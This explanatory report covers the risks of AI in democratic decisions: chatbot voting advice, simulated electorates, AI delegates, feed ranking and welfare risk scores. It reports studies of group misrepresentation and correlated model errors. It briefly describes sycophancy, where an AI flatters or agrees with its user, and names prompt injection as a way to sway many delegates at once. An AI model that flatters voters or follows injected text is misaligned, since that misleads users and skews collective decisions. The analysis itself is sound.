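# Risks of using AI in democratic governance: bias, echo chambers, divisive content and over-reliance on automated decisions

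## Where AI enters democratic decisions

Democratic governance includes elections, the consultations and local votes that governments hold between them, and the everyday decisions that officials make under the resulting laws and budgets. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now used in most of this work. Voters ask chatbots about candidates. Social media platforms use AI to rank political posts, governments use it to summarise public comments, and welfare offices use it to choose which claims to investigate. Researchers have also begun using AI systems to answer surveys and cast votes in place of people.

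Critics raise four main risks: bias, echo chambers, the amplification of divisive content, and over-reliance on automated decisions. But the technologies behind these uses differ enough that a risk that is serious for one may hardly exist for another.

### A city budget from opinion to decision

Suppose a city must decide how much to spend next year on parks, libraries and help with rent. *Citizen participation in the age of artificial intelligence*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, says that elected representatives still make the final decisions even where governments involve citizens between elections. But AI can enter the process at five points around the council's vote.

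Residents elect the council, and in some cities they also vote on which local projects receive public money, a process called participatory budgeting. A resident who has never heard of half the candidates, or who cannot decide between a cycle path and a new library roof, may ask a chatbot for advice on how to vote.

Residents also argue about the budget online, where the platform's software picks which posts each user sees and in what order. This affects which complaints look widespread.

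The council may want to know what the silent residents think. It could pay for a survey, or it could ask an AI system to answer as several thousand imagined residents and count the replies. In this simulated electorate, the AI stands in for voters. An AI delegate stands in for one particular person, casting votes or stating preferences on their behalf. Such delegates are still largely a prospect, but the OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* includes a future in which citizens own and configure them.

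Staff must also reduce the written comments to a few pages that councillors will read. *AI and Democracy* (George and Klaus, 2026) describes how Engaged California, a state programme for gathering residents' views, has used Anthropic's chatbot Claude and other AI tools to make sense of public input.

After the council adopts the budget, officials decide who qualifies for rent assistance and which claims need a second look. Software can recommend a decision on each case. This step attracts the least public debate, but it may matter more than the budget vote to a family behind on its rent.

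### How the systems work

Chatbots, simulated electorates and many newer summarising tools run on large language models (LLMs). Developers build an LLM in two stages. They first train it to continue text. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next piece more probable. After enough repetitions over enormous amounts of text, the model can plausibly continue almost any passage, including a political argument from the left or right. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, describe models at this stage as broadly reflecting the spread of political views in their training data. That spread may not match the public's views, because some people write far more than others.

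A model trained only to continue text makes a poor adviser because it may follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further to answer people, first by showing it example answers. They also ask human raters to compare answers to the same question and mark the better one, then adjust the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. The ratings make the model more useful, but they also build in the raters' tastes and the company's instructions to them. Summerfield and colleagues point out that raters tend to reward replies that echo their own sentiments. This is one source of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user.

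To make an LLM stand in for a voter, a researcher writes a persona prompt that describes a person's characteristics, such as age, education and political views, and asks the model to answer as that person would. One prompt might describe a 68-year-old retired nurse who rents a flat and usually votes for the centre-left. The researcher writes thousands of these prompts to match the make-up of the city's population, puts the same budget question to each persona, and adds up the answers. The model gives the answer that its training makes likely for someone who fits the description, without consulting any such person.

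A recommender system takes posts that people have already written, predicts how a given user will respond to each, and sorts them. Engagement ranking orders them by how likely the user is to click, reply, share or keep watching. Suppose a platform counts one reply as worth ten clicks. A council notice with a 20% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.20 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.30. An angry post about the same notice, with a 10% chance of a click and a 4% chance of a reply, scores 0.10 + 10 × 0.04 = 0.50 and appears higher. The weights can produce this ranking even if nobody at the platform wanted to promote anger.

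Welfare offices and other agencies often use risk scores, which estimate how likely an outcome is in a particular case, such as a claim containing a false statement. The agency uses a statistical model to find which recorded details were associated with that outcome in past cases. The model then scores each new claim, and officials investigate those above a threshold. Unlike an LLM, which produces text on whatever the user asks and can word it differently each time, a risk score is a single number for a single question, and it is normally the same for the same data. An auditor can therefore check it fairly directly, for instance by comparing how often it flags honest claimants in different groups. However, the score's quality depends on the agency's records, which reflect its own past choices about whom to check.

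### Four risks

Bias here means a systematic error. It leans the same way each time, so averaging repeated results does not remove it. It may disadvantage a party, an ethnic group or a neighbourhood. One form is political slant, a consistent lean towards one side in an AI system's answers to political questions. Language is a less obvious source of bias. The OECD's *Mapping the risks and challenges of using AI for citizen participation* warns that LLMs perform worse in languages with little training text, so a government may give less weight to comments in those languages.

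An echo chamber is a setting where people mostly meet views that match and reinforce their own. A feed can produce one by selecting agreeable posts, and a sycophantic chatbot could produce one for a single user. The extent of the harm is disputed, and Summerfield and colleagues note that recent work has questioned whether echo chambers increase partisanship.

A ranking system amplifies divisive content when it shows hostile posts, or posts that set one group against another, to more people than would otherwise have seen them. This can happen without an echo chamber, as when users see many posts from the other side but only the most insulting ones. Researchers worry most about affective polarization, the difference between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other.

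Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's output without enough checking. It includes automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The OECD attributes it partly to a belief that AI outputs are neutral and impartial. Errors from LLMs can also be hard to notice because their false statements can read as smoothly as their true ones.

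| Where AI enters | Usual system | Main risks at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Advising voters | LLM chatbot | Bias, if answers favour one side; echo chambers, if the chatbot agrees with each user; over-reliance, if voters do not check |
| Standing in for voters | LLM with persona prompts | Bias, if simulated members of a group answer unlike real ones; over-reliance, if a government treats the simulation as a survey |
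| Summarising public input | LLM or software that groups similar comments | Bias, if minority views drop out; over-reliance, if nobody returns to the originals |
| Ranking public discussion | Recommender system | Echo chambers, if feeds select agreeable posts; amplification, if hostile posts attract more engagement |
| Recommending decisions on cases | Risk score | Bias, if past records reflect unequal treatment; over-reliance, if officials approve whatever the system recommends |

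### From a biased answer to a biased decision

Whether a biased output changes the collective result depends partly on how close the vote is. Suppose that 1,000 residents must choose between a park and a library, and that AI delegates vote for all of them. 520 residents prefer the park, but the delegates record 50 of these as votes for the library, which wins by 530 votes to 470. The misrepresentation error, meaning the gap between the vote share an AI gives a group and the share that the group itself reported, is five percentage points. If 600 residents had preferred the park, it would still have won by 550 to 450 despite the same error. The result also depends heavily on the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns individual votes into one collective result.

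A chatbot's political slant may matter even if it is too slight for any one user to notice. Summerfield and colleagues argue that weak biases could shift the distribution of political beliefs when millions of people consult the same chatbot.

It also matters whether AI influences an opinion or replaces a decision. A voter who asks a chatbot about the library can ignore the answer, read a newspaper and vote as she likes. If the city uses a model to simulate a resident's opinion, she has no such choice and may never learn that the simulation was used in place of her own view. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), a policy brief from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, says that AI should support citizen participation and not replace it.

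In practice, the line between advising on a decision and making it can be hard to find. An AI-generated summary leaves the decision with the council, but councillors who read nothing else can respond only to what the summary contains. A risk score is formally advice to an official, but if the official has two minutes per case and approves every recommendation, the software in effect determines the outcome. Human oversight means that a person can check, correct or stop an AI system's output before or after it takes effect. It helps only when that person has the time and authority to disagree.

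### The case for using AI

Each of these tools should be compared with democracy as people practise it now, where participation is patchy. Dimock (2026) notes in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* that US midterms and primaries often have lower turnout and offer voters little information. Consultations and local budget votes tend to reach even fewer people, and those who take part may differ from those who don't. An AI delegate that is right about an absent resident's views most of the time might represent that resident better than having no input at all. Supporters still have to show that such delegates are right often enough, and that this holds for the residents who are most often absent.

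Even people who vote have limited attention for it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a story about a Los Angeles woman who asked Claude for help with a ballot that listed dozens of local contests. The information needed for such a ballot is seldom in one place, and Americans surveyed for AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) said factual election information had become harder to find since 2024. A chatbot that explained each contest accurately and even-handedly would help these voters.

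Governments also struggle to read everything the public sends them. The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and one that draws 30,000 responses takes 25 analysts three months to process, according to the OECD. France's national consultation of 2019, the Grand Débat, gathered 1.9 million submissions online. At the British rate, the same 25 analysts would need almost sixteen years to process them. Without AI summaries, officials would often read only a sample, search for keywords, or leave the submissions unread. AI can also help more people contribute. The European Union used machine translation to take submissions in all 24 of its official languages during its Conference on the Future of Europe.

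The OECD reports that, across its member countries, 69% of people who think they can influence government decisions have high trust in government, compared with 22% of those who think they cannot. This is a correlation, and trust may encourage people to feel heard as much as the reverse. Using AI to read public submissions faster would not oblige a government to act on them, and the OECD acknowledges that AI cannot repair the disconnection between citizen participation and the decisions that follow. It also counts delay in adopting AI as a risk, since a government without these tools may hear from fewer people or cancel a consultation it lacks the resources to analyse.

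### How many people and governments use it

Few US adults ask AI chatbots for voting advice. A Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults in October 2026 found that 8% were using chatbots for information about that year's elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). About half of adults use chatbots for some purpose. Election use was 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among older adults, according to a local news report, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Of those who used chatbots for election information, 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for, or roughly 3% of all adults.

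Surveys that ask broader questions about chatbot use find higher shares. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April poll of 1,000 US adults, 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves a sizeable minority who do so at least occasionally, and 63% were uncomfortable with using one to help pick a candidate. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that 13% of US adults got news from chatbots. *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다* (Lee, 2026) cites figures for weekly use of chatbots for news of 10% worldwide and 14% in South Korea, where the share doubled in a year.

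Many more people encounter AI without seeking it out. Eddy (2026) reports in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 77% of US adults see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes. A voter who searches for a candidate's name may therefore get an AI answer without opening a chatbot.

The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) covers 36 member countries, excluding Germany and the United States, and 35 of them use AI somewhere in government. Twenty-seven use it in public services, and 13 use it to support policymaking. Fifteen use generative AI, which produces new text or images, to write reports or summaries that inform decisions. These counts largely describe practice up to the end of 2024, so current use is probably higher. For the United States, George and Klaus cite a 2024 Ernst & Young survey in which 64% of federal employees and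 51% of state and local employees said they used an AI application daily or several times a week.

AI use in citizen participation is at an earlier stage. Of 50 cases the OECD collected from 22 countries, 32 were pilots or one-off projects. Simulated voters are newer still. Companies already buy AI "personae" for market research, and the OECD considers it highly plausible that similar tools for simulating citizens will follow soon. Dimock already lists synthetic AI surveys among the reasons the 2026 midterms were hard to poll.

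Checks on government AI have spread more slowly than the systems. Only 14 of the 36 countries in the OECD's survey require a risk assessment before deployment, and 11 audit systems afterwards. Eight have a way for citizens to give feedback or complain.

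## Which groups are misrepresented when AI stands in for voters

A simulated electorate can come close to the real election result and still be badly wrong about some groups of voters. In tests on three US presidential elections, the most consistent errors were for men and voters with no education beyond high school, and the largest error for any racial group was for Native Americans in 2020.

### From survey profile to group total

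Researchers test a simulated electorate against a survey in which real people reported how they voted. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, used the American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey of US voters. They reduced each respondent to six details: race or ethnicity, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics. One profile describes a 40-year-old white woman with at most a high school diploma who calls herself liberal and always follows politics.

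The researchers use this profile to write a persona prompt, have the model name one of two candidates, and record that name as the person's predicted vote. They then total the predicted votes for each group and compare the totals with the answers the same people gave in the survey.

A campaign or government would normally not compare simulated voters with real ones, because the simulation is meant to save it from having to ask real voters. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) describes focus groups of AI-generated voters as a coming product for political campaigns. Qi and colleagues list other uses, including estimating the preferences of people who abstain or whom surveys fail to reach. There is no reported vote to check those estimates against, so confidence in the method has to come from results for people who voted and answered surveys.

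### The first silicon samples

The method took shape in *Out of One, Many*, where Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, thousands of first-person backstories based on real survey respondents. They called the results "silicon samples" and coined the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how closely the patterns in a model's answers match those in real groups.

To correct for the unrepresentative mix of people behind a model's training text, Argyle and colleagues took the mix of people from a representative survey and used the model only to predict how each kind of person votes:

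P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B)

Here V is a vote, B is a backstory, and the sum runs over all backstories. The survey gives P(B), the share of the population that fits each backstory, and the model gives P(V | B), the probability of the vote given the backstory. The correction fixes the mix of people but not the model's errors about how a particular kind of person votes.

GPT-3 predicted the overall vote well. Its average probability of a Republican vote in 2012 was 39.1%, against 40.4% among the real respondents. The gap was wider in 2016 (43.2% against 47.7%) and 2020 (47.2% against 41.2%). Its predictions matched individual respondents' votes 85% to 89% of the time. The match was 97% for strong partisans, as expected given that the backstories included party identification, but only 53% to 62% for independents who leaned towards neither party, against 50% for random guessing. People with little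 interest in politics were also harder to predict than those with a lot. Argyle and colleagues point out that pure independents are hard to predict because they are the least likely to vote. For the same reason, they might be the people a government would most want to simulate.

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) built personas from 7,530 ANES respondents and asked ChatGPT to rate, from 0 to 100, how warmly each persona felt towards groups such as Republicans, Muslims and immigrants. The overall averages were similar to the real ones, but the answers varied too little, and simulated partisans were more hostile to the other side than real partisans were.

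Simulated responses that vary too little can mislead researchers who use them to plan studies. Bisbee and colleagues calculated how many partisans a researcher would need to interview to detect a rise in affective polarization since 2012. They got 33 from the ChatGPT data and nearly ten times as many from the human data. Almost half of the relationships between people's characteristics and their feelings in the ChatGPT data differed significantly from those in the human data, and about a third of these ran in the opposite direction. The same prompt also produced different results in April and July 2023 because the underlying model had changed.

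Li, Li and Qiu (2025) trace the uniformity to models' tendency to give the most common response. Suppose that 60% of retired nurses in a city would choose a new park over a library. A model that gives the most likely answer for each nurse will choose the park every time. The simulated support for the park will then be 100%, which is 40 points too high, even though each answer was the best available guess.

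These were early models, but later studies have not settled the matter. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports a recent analysis of the European Social Survey in which the median correlation between simulated and real country averages rose from -0.03 to 0.52 when the researchers added the country's name to the prompt. It also cites a review of 25 studies, which found that simulations reproduced some outcomes well but misrepresented some groups.

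### How high accuracy can hide a large error

Qi and colleagues separate two measures that are easy to confuse. Individual accuracy is the share of people whose predicted vote matches the vote they reported:

Accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[ŷⱼ = yⱼ]

N is the number of people, yⱼ is the vote that person j reported, and ŷⱼ is the predicted vote. The bracket counts as 1 when the two match and 0 when they don't. The misrepresentation error compares totals for a group r:

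εᵣ = |ŝᵣ − sᵣ|

Here sᵣ is the share of the group that reported voting for one of the two options, and ŝᵣ is the predicted share.

Every wrong prediction lowers accuracy, but wrong predictions in opposite directions cancel out in a group's total. If the model wrongly predicts the park for a share a of the group and wrongly predicts the library for a share b, then the group's accuracy is 1 − (a + b) and its misrepresentation error is |a − b|. Two groups can therefore have the same accuracy and very different misrepresentation errors.

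Suppose that 1,000 residents in three districts choose between a park and a library, and a model predicts their votes.

| District | Residents | Prefer the park | Library voters predicted as park | Park voters predicted as library | Predicted for the park | Accuracy | Misrepresentation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 200 (40%) | 43 | 33 | 210 (42%) | 84.8% | 2 points |
| B | 400 | 220 (55%) | 32 | 26 | 226 (56.5%) | 85.5% | 1.5 points |
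| C | 100 | 45 (45%) | 15 | 1 | 59 (59%) | 84% | 14 points |
| All | 1,000 | 465 (46.5%) | 90 | 60 | 495 (49.5%) | 85% | 3 points |

The model is about equally accurate in every district, and its citywide total is only three points off. But in district C, nearly all its mistakes favour the park. A council that relied on the simulation would believe that district C was the keenest on the park, when most of its residents wanted the library. The council could not detect this mistake from the accuracy figure or the citywide total.

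### Errors by race, gender and education

The numbers in this example follow a pattern that Qi and colleagues found in real data. They simulated 3,793 voters from 2012, 1,978 from 2016 and 5,141 from 2020, all of whom reported voting for one of the two main presidential candidates. For the simulations, they used Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model that outsiders can steer only through prompts, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model that researchers can run and modify on their own computers.

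For 2020, both models predicted about 85% of individual votes correctly. Claude's estimate of the overall Democratic share was off by 3.1 points and Llama's by 1.4. But among Native American voters, Claude overestimated the Democratic share by 13.5 points and Llama by 13.6. The group had only 89 respondents, so the error amounts to about twelve people. It is too large to be due to chance alone, but its exact size is uncertain, and the earlier surveys had too few Native American respondents to show whether it recurs.

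Other errors for racial groups varied from one election to the next. In 2020 both models were within a point for Black voters, while Llama overstated the Democratic share of Asian and Pacific Islander voters by 7.8 points. In 2016 none of Claude's errors for racial groups was statistically distinguishable from zero. An audit of one election is therefore a poor guide to which racial groups a model will misrepresent in the next.

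Errors by gender and education were more consistent. In every election, both models predicted too few Democratic votes among men and among people with at most a high school education.

| Predicted minus reported Democratic share, in points | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, Claude | −8.5 | −9.4 | −10.6 |
| Men, Llama | −12.0 | −13.7 | −2.7 |
| High school or less, Claude | −4.7 | −7.6 | −10.8 |
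| High school or less, Llama | −11.0 | −16.2 | −6.3 |

Claude also overestimated the Democratic vote among women, by 3.3 to 8.6 points. The simulated gender gap was about three times the real one with Claude, and 2.3 to 3 times with Llama. In 2020, the women in the survey were roughly 5.5 points more Democratic than the men, but in Claude's simulation the difference was nearly 20 points. A campaign that planned its advertising around the simulation would greatly overestimate the divide between men and women.

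The errors were even larger for some combinations of characteristics. The models repeatedly underestimated the Democratic share by 15 to 22 points among Hispanic men and among Hispanic voters with at most a high school education. Small subgroups can produce large errors by chance, and Qi and colleagues do not claim that these figures prove an additional bias. But the pattern recurred across elections and in both models, and some of these subgroups had more than 200 members.

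The study may understate or overstate how well AI models predict votes. It left out party identification, which would have made votes much easier to predict. But news organisations and researchers have published vote shares by group for all three elections, and the models may have learned some of these figures in training. No such figures would exist for a real forecast. The study also covers only two models and one country with two main parties. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work on the 2024 European Parliament elections in which accuracy varied substantially between countries and languages.

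### Which details to leave out of a profile

To find the source of the errors, Qi and colleagues gave the models one detail about a voter at a time. When a profile contained only a gender, Claude gave the same answer in all 20 repetitions, with every simulated man voting for one candidate and every simulated woman for the other. Its answers were just as uniform when the profile contained only race or only education. Llama's answers followed a similar but less rigid pattern, and it declined to answer half of the gender-only prompts.

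A full profile with all six details reduced these stereotypes. The simulated differences between racial groups were close to the real ones in both models, but the simulated gender gap was still 3.6 times its real size with Claude and 2.3 times with Llama.

The researchers then reran the 2020 simulation, removing one detail at a time from the full profile. Without gender, Claude's largest error for men or women fell from 10.7 points to 6.2, and Llama's from 4.9 to 3.8. Without education, Claude's largest error for an educational group fell from 10.9 points to 3.9, while Llama's did not change significantly. Removing race instead raised the average error across racial groups by about 40% in both models, from 4.3 points to 6.1 with Claude and from 4.9 to 6.9 with Llama. None of these changes significantly lowered individual accuracy.

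This is probably because the label "man" adds little to what a profile already contains. If men are somewhat more Republican partly because more of them are conservative, the ideology field already accounts for that part of the difference. A model that adjusts its prediction for "conservative" and again for "man" counts that part twice.

Race carries information that the other fields lack. A Black voter who calls herself conservative may well vote Democratic, and a model given her ideology but not her race will probably predict her vote incorrectly. When Qi and colleagues removed the race field, Claude's predicted Democratic share for Black voters went from almost exactly right to 18.5 points too low.

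In hiring, fairness often means treating similar candidates from different groups alike, and hiding race from the evaluator may help. A simulated electorate, however, has to reproduce the real differences between groups, so hiding a detail from the model is fair only if the model predicts worse with it. Only testing can show whether it does, and the answer may change with the model, as it did for education here. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) compared many ways of setting up silicon samples, and those that most often outperformed a benchmark built from real respondents used little or no demographic information.

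### Why repetition and fairness instructions failed

An LLM's answers can vary, so one remedy is to ask it several times and take the majority answer. This works well when mistakes are random. If a model had a 30% chance of being wrong about a voter each time, independently of its other answers, the majority of five answers would be wrong 16% of the time.

When a model predicted the wrong candidate for a profile, it usually did so in all five runs. Claude predicted the same vote every time for more than 99% of respondents, and Llama for 84% to 90%. Using five runs per voter did not change the largest racial error by a statistically significant amount in any election. Averaging the five answers for each voter, instead of taking the majority, changed group errors by at most 1.5 points. Errors that lean the same way across a group can also remain after the votes are counted, depending on the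 aggregation rule.

Qi and colleagues also tried asking for fairness by adding an instruction to weigh individual factors such as ideology and to "avoid systematically under-representing the voting preferences" of the respondent's racial or ethnic community. With Claude, this made the results worse. In 2020, the error for Native American voters rose from 12.4 points in a single run to 25.8. In 2012, the error for Asian and Pacific Islander voters rose from 4 points to 14.

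This is partly because the instruction's wording presupposes that a racial community has a shared voting preference and warns against giving that preference too little weight. Claude was already predicting too many Democratic votes for both groups, and the instruction pushed its predictions further in that direction. But Claude's individual accuracy in 2020 rose slightly, from 84.7% to 85.0%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have counted the instruction as an improvement.

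A longer prompt that put individual evidence and community representation in separate blocks did less damage with Claude but did not reliably improve its predictions. It improved Llama's predictions for 2012 and 2016, which had leaned Republican overall. The prompt largely removed this lean, which reduced the errors for most groups, but Llama still predicted that men and less educated voters were more Republican than they were. For 2020, when Llama had no such lean, the prompt made no significant difference.

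Finally, the researchers altered Llama's internal calculations. They recorded its internal activity for 100 white voters and 100 voters from other racial groups, extracted the main difference between the two sets, and added it to the calculations for every voter. This moved 315 simulated voters towards the Democratic candidate and 52 towards the Republican. The overall error grew from 1.4 points to 6.6, and the largest racial error did not fall. Changing the contents of the profile was the only method Qi and colleagues tried that reliably reduced an error for particular groups, and it required knowing the right answer in advance.

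### Personal delegates and augmented democracy

The owner of an AI delegate could train it and correct its mistakes, unlike the people represented in a simulated electorate. In a 2018 TED talk, Hidalgo, a Chilean physicist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that such delegates could let citizens take part directly in legislation, an idea he calls augmented democracy.

He starts from the premise that citizens have too little attention for direct democracy, which would require them to vote on bills themselves. The US House of Representatives considered more than 6,000 bills in a single two-year Congress. Even in a more modest scheme, in which Madrid let residents decide how to spend €30 million, only a few proposals drew more than a few dozen votes. He argues that software could read every bill, so a country could have a senate with as many members as it has citizens.

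In *Augmented Democracy*, Hidalgo describes an experiment in which a user would volunteer data, such as questionnaire answers or a record of what she reads, and choose a prediction algorithm from an open marketplace. The algorithm would predict her vote on a bill, she would correct it when it was wrong, and the system would add up the predictions for all users. She could approve each vote or let the algorithm vote automatically. If every user chose an algorithm that copied their elected representative, the outcome would be the same as today's. Hidalgo proposes only unofficial, non-binding experiments, and he acknowledged that the technology was not ready to represent people well.

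AI delegates might also make referendums less crude. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* points out that a popular idea can fail at the ballot because of its wording, and that its supporters may then wait years for another vote. Legislators, by contrast, can amend a bill and try again. A delegate that had learned a voter's preferences could, in principle, respond to each new draft of a proposal.

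*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) tested one part of this idea with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website, 267 volunteers had made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies drawn from 67 proposals in the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers fine-tuned six LLMs on the choices and demographic details of half the volunteers, then used the models to predict the other half's choices. The best model, Llama-2, was right 76.7% of the time and three others about 70%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

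The LLMs were more accurate than a "bundle rule" in 21 of 24 comparisons. The rule assumes that people on the left always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. When left-wing volunteers chose a Lula proposal over one that was not in his programme, every LLM predicted this at least 80% of the time, compared with 71% for the bundle rule. The LLMs were also right 65% to 77% of the time when both proposals came from the same candidate and party loyalty could not predict the choice.

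All six models' predictions were less accurate for conservatives and centrists than for people on the left, and less accurate for people without a college education than for graduates. These differences remained when the researchers retrained the models on equal numbers from each group, so they were not simply due to the volunteers being mostly left-wing and educated. Qi and colleagues, using different models in another country, also found that less educated voters were at a disadvantage.

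The models in this experiment had seen none of the choices of the people they were predicting, so it was not a full test of a personal delegate. A delegate trained on its owner's past decisions should do better. Gudiño and colleagues found some evidence for this at the group level, where GPT-3.5 Turbo improved estimates of overall preferences more when it had a sample of each person's own choices.

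More data could also widen the gap between groups. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) notes that people differ greatly in how much text and video they produce. A journalist's delegate would have thousands of pages to learn from, while a cleaner's might have only a short questionnaire. Some of the models were also inconsistent, in some cases giving the same answer less than 70% of the time when the order of the two proposals was reversed. Gudiño-Rosero concludes that today's LLMs are not ready for a full system of augmented democracy.

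### What existing representation loses

Defenders of AI delegates can reply that elected representatives are inaccurate too. A voter who wants higher pensions and lower immigration may find no party that offers both. Hidalgo describes politicians as "packages" full of compromises, and the bundle rule quantifies the loss. Even critics accept part of this argument. Calvo (2022), in *Digital Twins and Democracy*, writes that representatives cannot fully absorb what citizens have to say. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) concedes that politicians often represent voters poorly and that experiments with AI delegates are worth running.

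But the bundle rule is an easy standard to meet. It measures how well a party's programme predicts a citizen's choices, while representatives also negotiate, respond to events and answer for their decisions at the next election. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* objects that delegates built from an initial survey treat preferences as fixed, when people often change their minds through debate with those who disagree. Regular updates could partly solve this, though they would not replace the debate. It is also unclear why the losing side should accept a result based on predictions it cannot inspect.

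A party's programme is public, so a voter can see where it departs from her views and hold the party responsible. A delegate makes its mistakes privately, one vote at a time, so she will find them only by checking. The evidence from Brazil suggests that people without a college education would have more mistakes to find. If they have to check every vote, the delegate saves them little time.

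## How voting rules cancel or preserve AI errors

Many mistakes by AI delegates can cancel out in a large vote if they are independent, meaning that an error about one voter doesn't make an error about another more likely. But delegates that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and adding more delegates does not fix this. How much these shared mistakes affect the result then depends on how the votes are counted.

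### Independent and shared errors

Suppose 10,000 residents choose between a park and a library, and each resident's delegate has a 15% chance of voting for the wrong one. On average, 1,500 votes will be wrong. If the errors are independent, the actual number will stay close to 1,500, because a higher error rate in one part of the city tends to offset a lower rate in another.

Independent errors that affect both sides at the same rate make the result closer but rarely change the winner. If 52% of residents prefer the park, it will get 51.4% of the delegates' votes on average (0.52 × 0.85 + 0.48 × 0.15). It would lose less than once in 10,000 repeats of the vote.

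To see what happens when errors are shared, let Xᵢ be 1 if delegate i votes wrongly and 0 if not. Each Xᵢ has variance σ², and each pair has correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for delegates that always err together. The variance of the total number of errors is the sum of the n individual variances and the n(n − 1) covariances between delegates, each equal to ρσ²:

Var(X₁ + … + Xₙ) = nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²

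The share of wrong votes is this total divided by n, so its variance is smaller by a factor of n²:

Var(X̄) = σ²/n + (n − 1)ρσ²/n = σ²[(1 − ρ)/n + ρ]

The first term in the brackets shrinks as the number of delegates grows. The second does not.

With a 15% error rate, the variance of a single delegate's error, σ², is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. If 10,000 delegates make independent errors, the standard deviation of the share of wrong votes is √(0.1275/10,000), or about 0.4 percentage points. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.05, the standard deviation rises to √(0.1275 × 0.0501), or about 8 points, so the share of wrong votes could easily be 7% or 23%. The 10,000 delegates are then only as reliable as 20 independent ones, and increasing their number to a million would barely help.

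The direction of the errors matters too. Suppose 23% of votes are wrong, with 15 points going to the library by mistake and 8 to the park. The park's share falls from 52% to 45%, and it loses. A stereotype or a misleading phrase in a proposal can easily cause this imbalance, because it pushes many delegates the same way.

### Why delegates make the same mistakes

Delegates built on the same model differ only in what they know about their owners. If the model wrongly assumes that renters dislike parks, the assumption can affect every renter's delegate. An attacker could also exploit this, because wording that sways one delegate may sway thousands. Gudiño-Rosero studied prompt injection, an attack in which someone writes text that manipulates an AI system reading it.

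*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of uniformity in the opinions of AI agents on a public website, where the agents interview their users and then join discussions for them. The researchers scored how similar the agents' opinions were within each discussion, with 1 meaning the closest match. Opinions that agents wrote from stored notes averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those based on an interview about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes opened with the same phrase. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. The results suggest that the model's own view of a topic can crowd out the user's, although only 33 opinions came from topic interviews and similar wording need not mean identical votes.

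Using several companies' models may help less than one would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. When two models both erred on one set of exam questions, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would have produced a match 33% of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters.

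Shared errors also limit the gain from having models vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it.

These tests used questions with correct answers, and models' errors may be correlated differently when they predict people's preferences. Still, the two models in the US election simulations came from different companies and made nearly the same error about Native American voters in 2020.

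### An early test with Zurich projects

*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) compared AI voters with 180 university students who had taken part in an online participatory budgeting experiment. The students voted on how to divide 60,000 Swiss francs among 24 possible projects in Zurich, such as night buses and bird houses. The same list and voting instructions went to 180 simulated voters running on OpenAI's GPT-4 and 180 on Meta's LLaMA-2. The researchers ranked the projects by total support in each group and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites.

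The ballot format mattered more for the AI voters than for the students. In the four formats, voters approved any number of projects, chose exactly five, divided ten points among projects, or ranked their top five. The students' collective rankings were similar across formats, with an average τ of 0.81. The average was 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for LLaMA-2, which often gave out more than its ten points.

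The order of the list also changed the results. When the researchers reversed it, the correlation between LLaMA-2's old and new rankings was slightly negative (τ = −0.2). Reversing the list affected GPT-4 less, but reversing the projects' identification numbers made some of its least popular projects more popular. Neither model simply favoured the top of the list, a bias that would have been easy to correct. Individual AI voters gave convincing reasons for their choices, so the problem was visible only in the totals. The students saw only one order, so we can't tell from this study whether people would have been more consistent.

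When every delegate reads the same list, an order effect is a shared error. Shuffling the list separately for each delegate should make part of the error independent, although Yang and colleagues did not test this.

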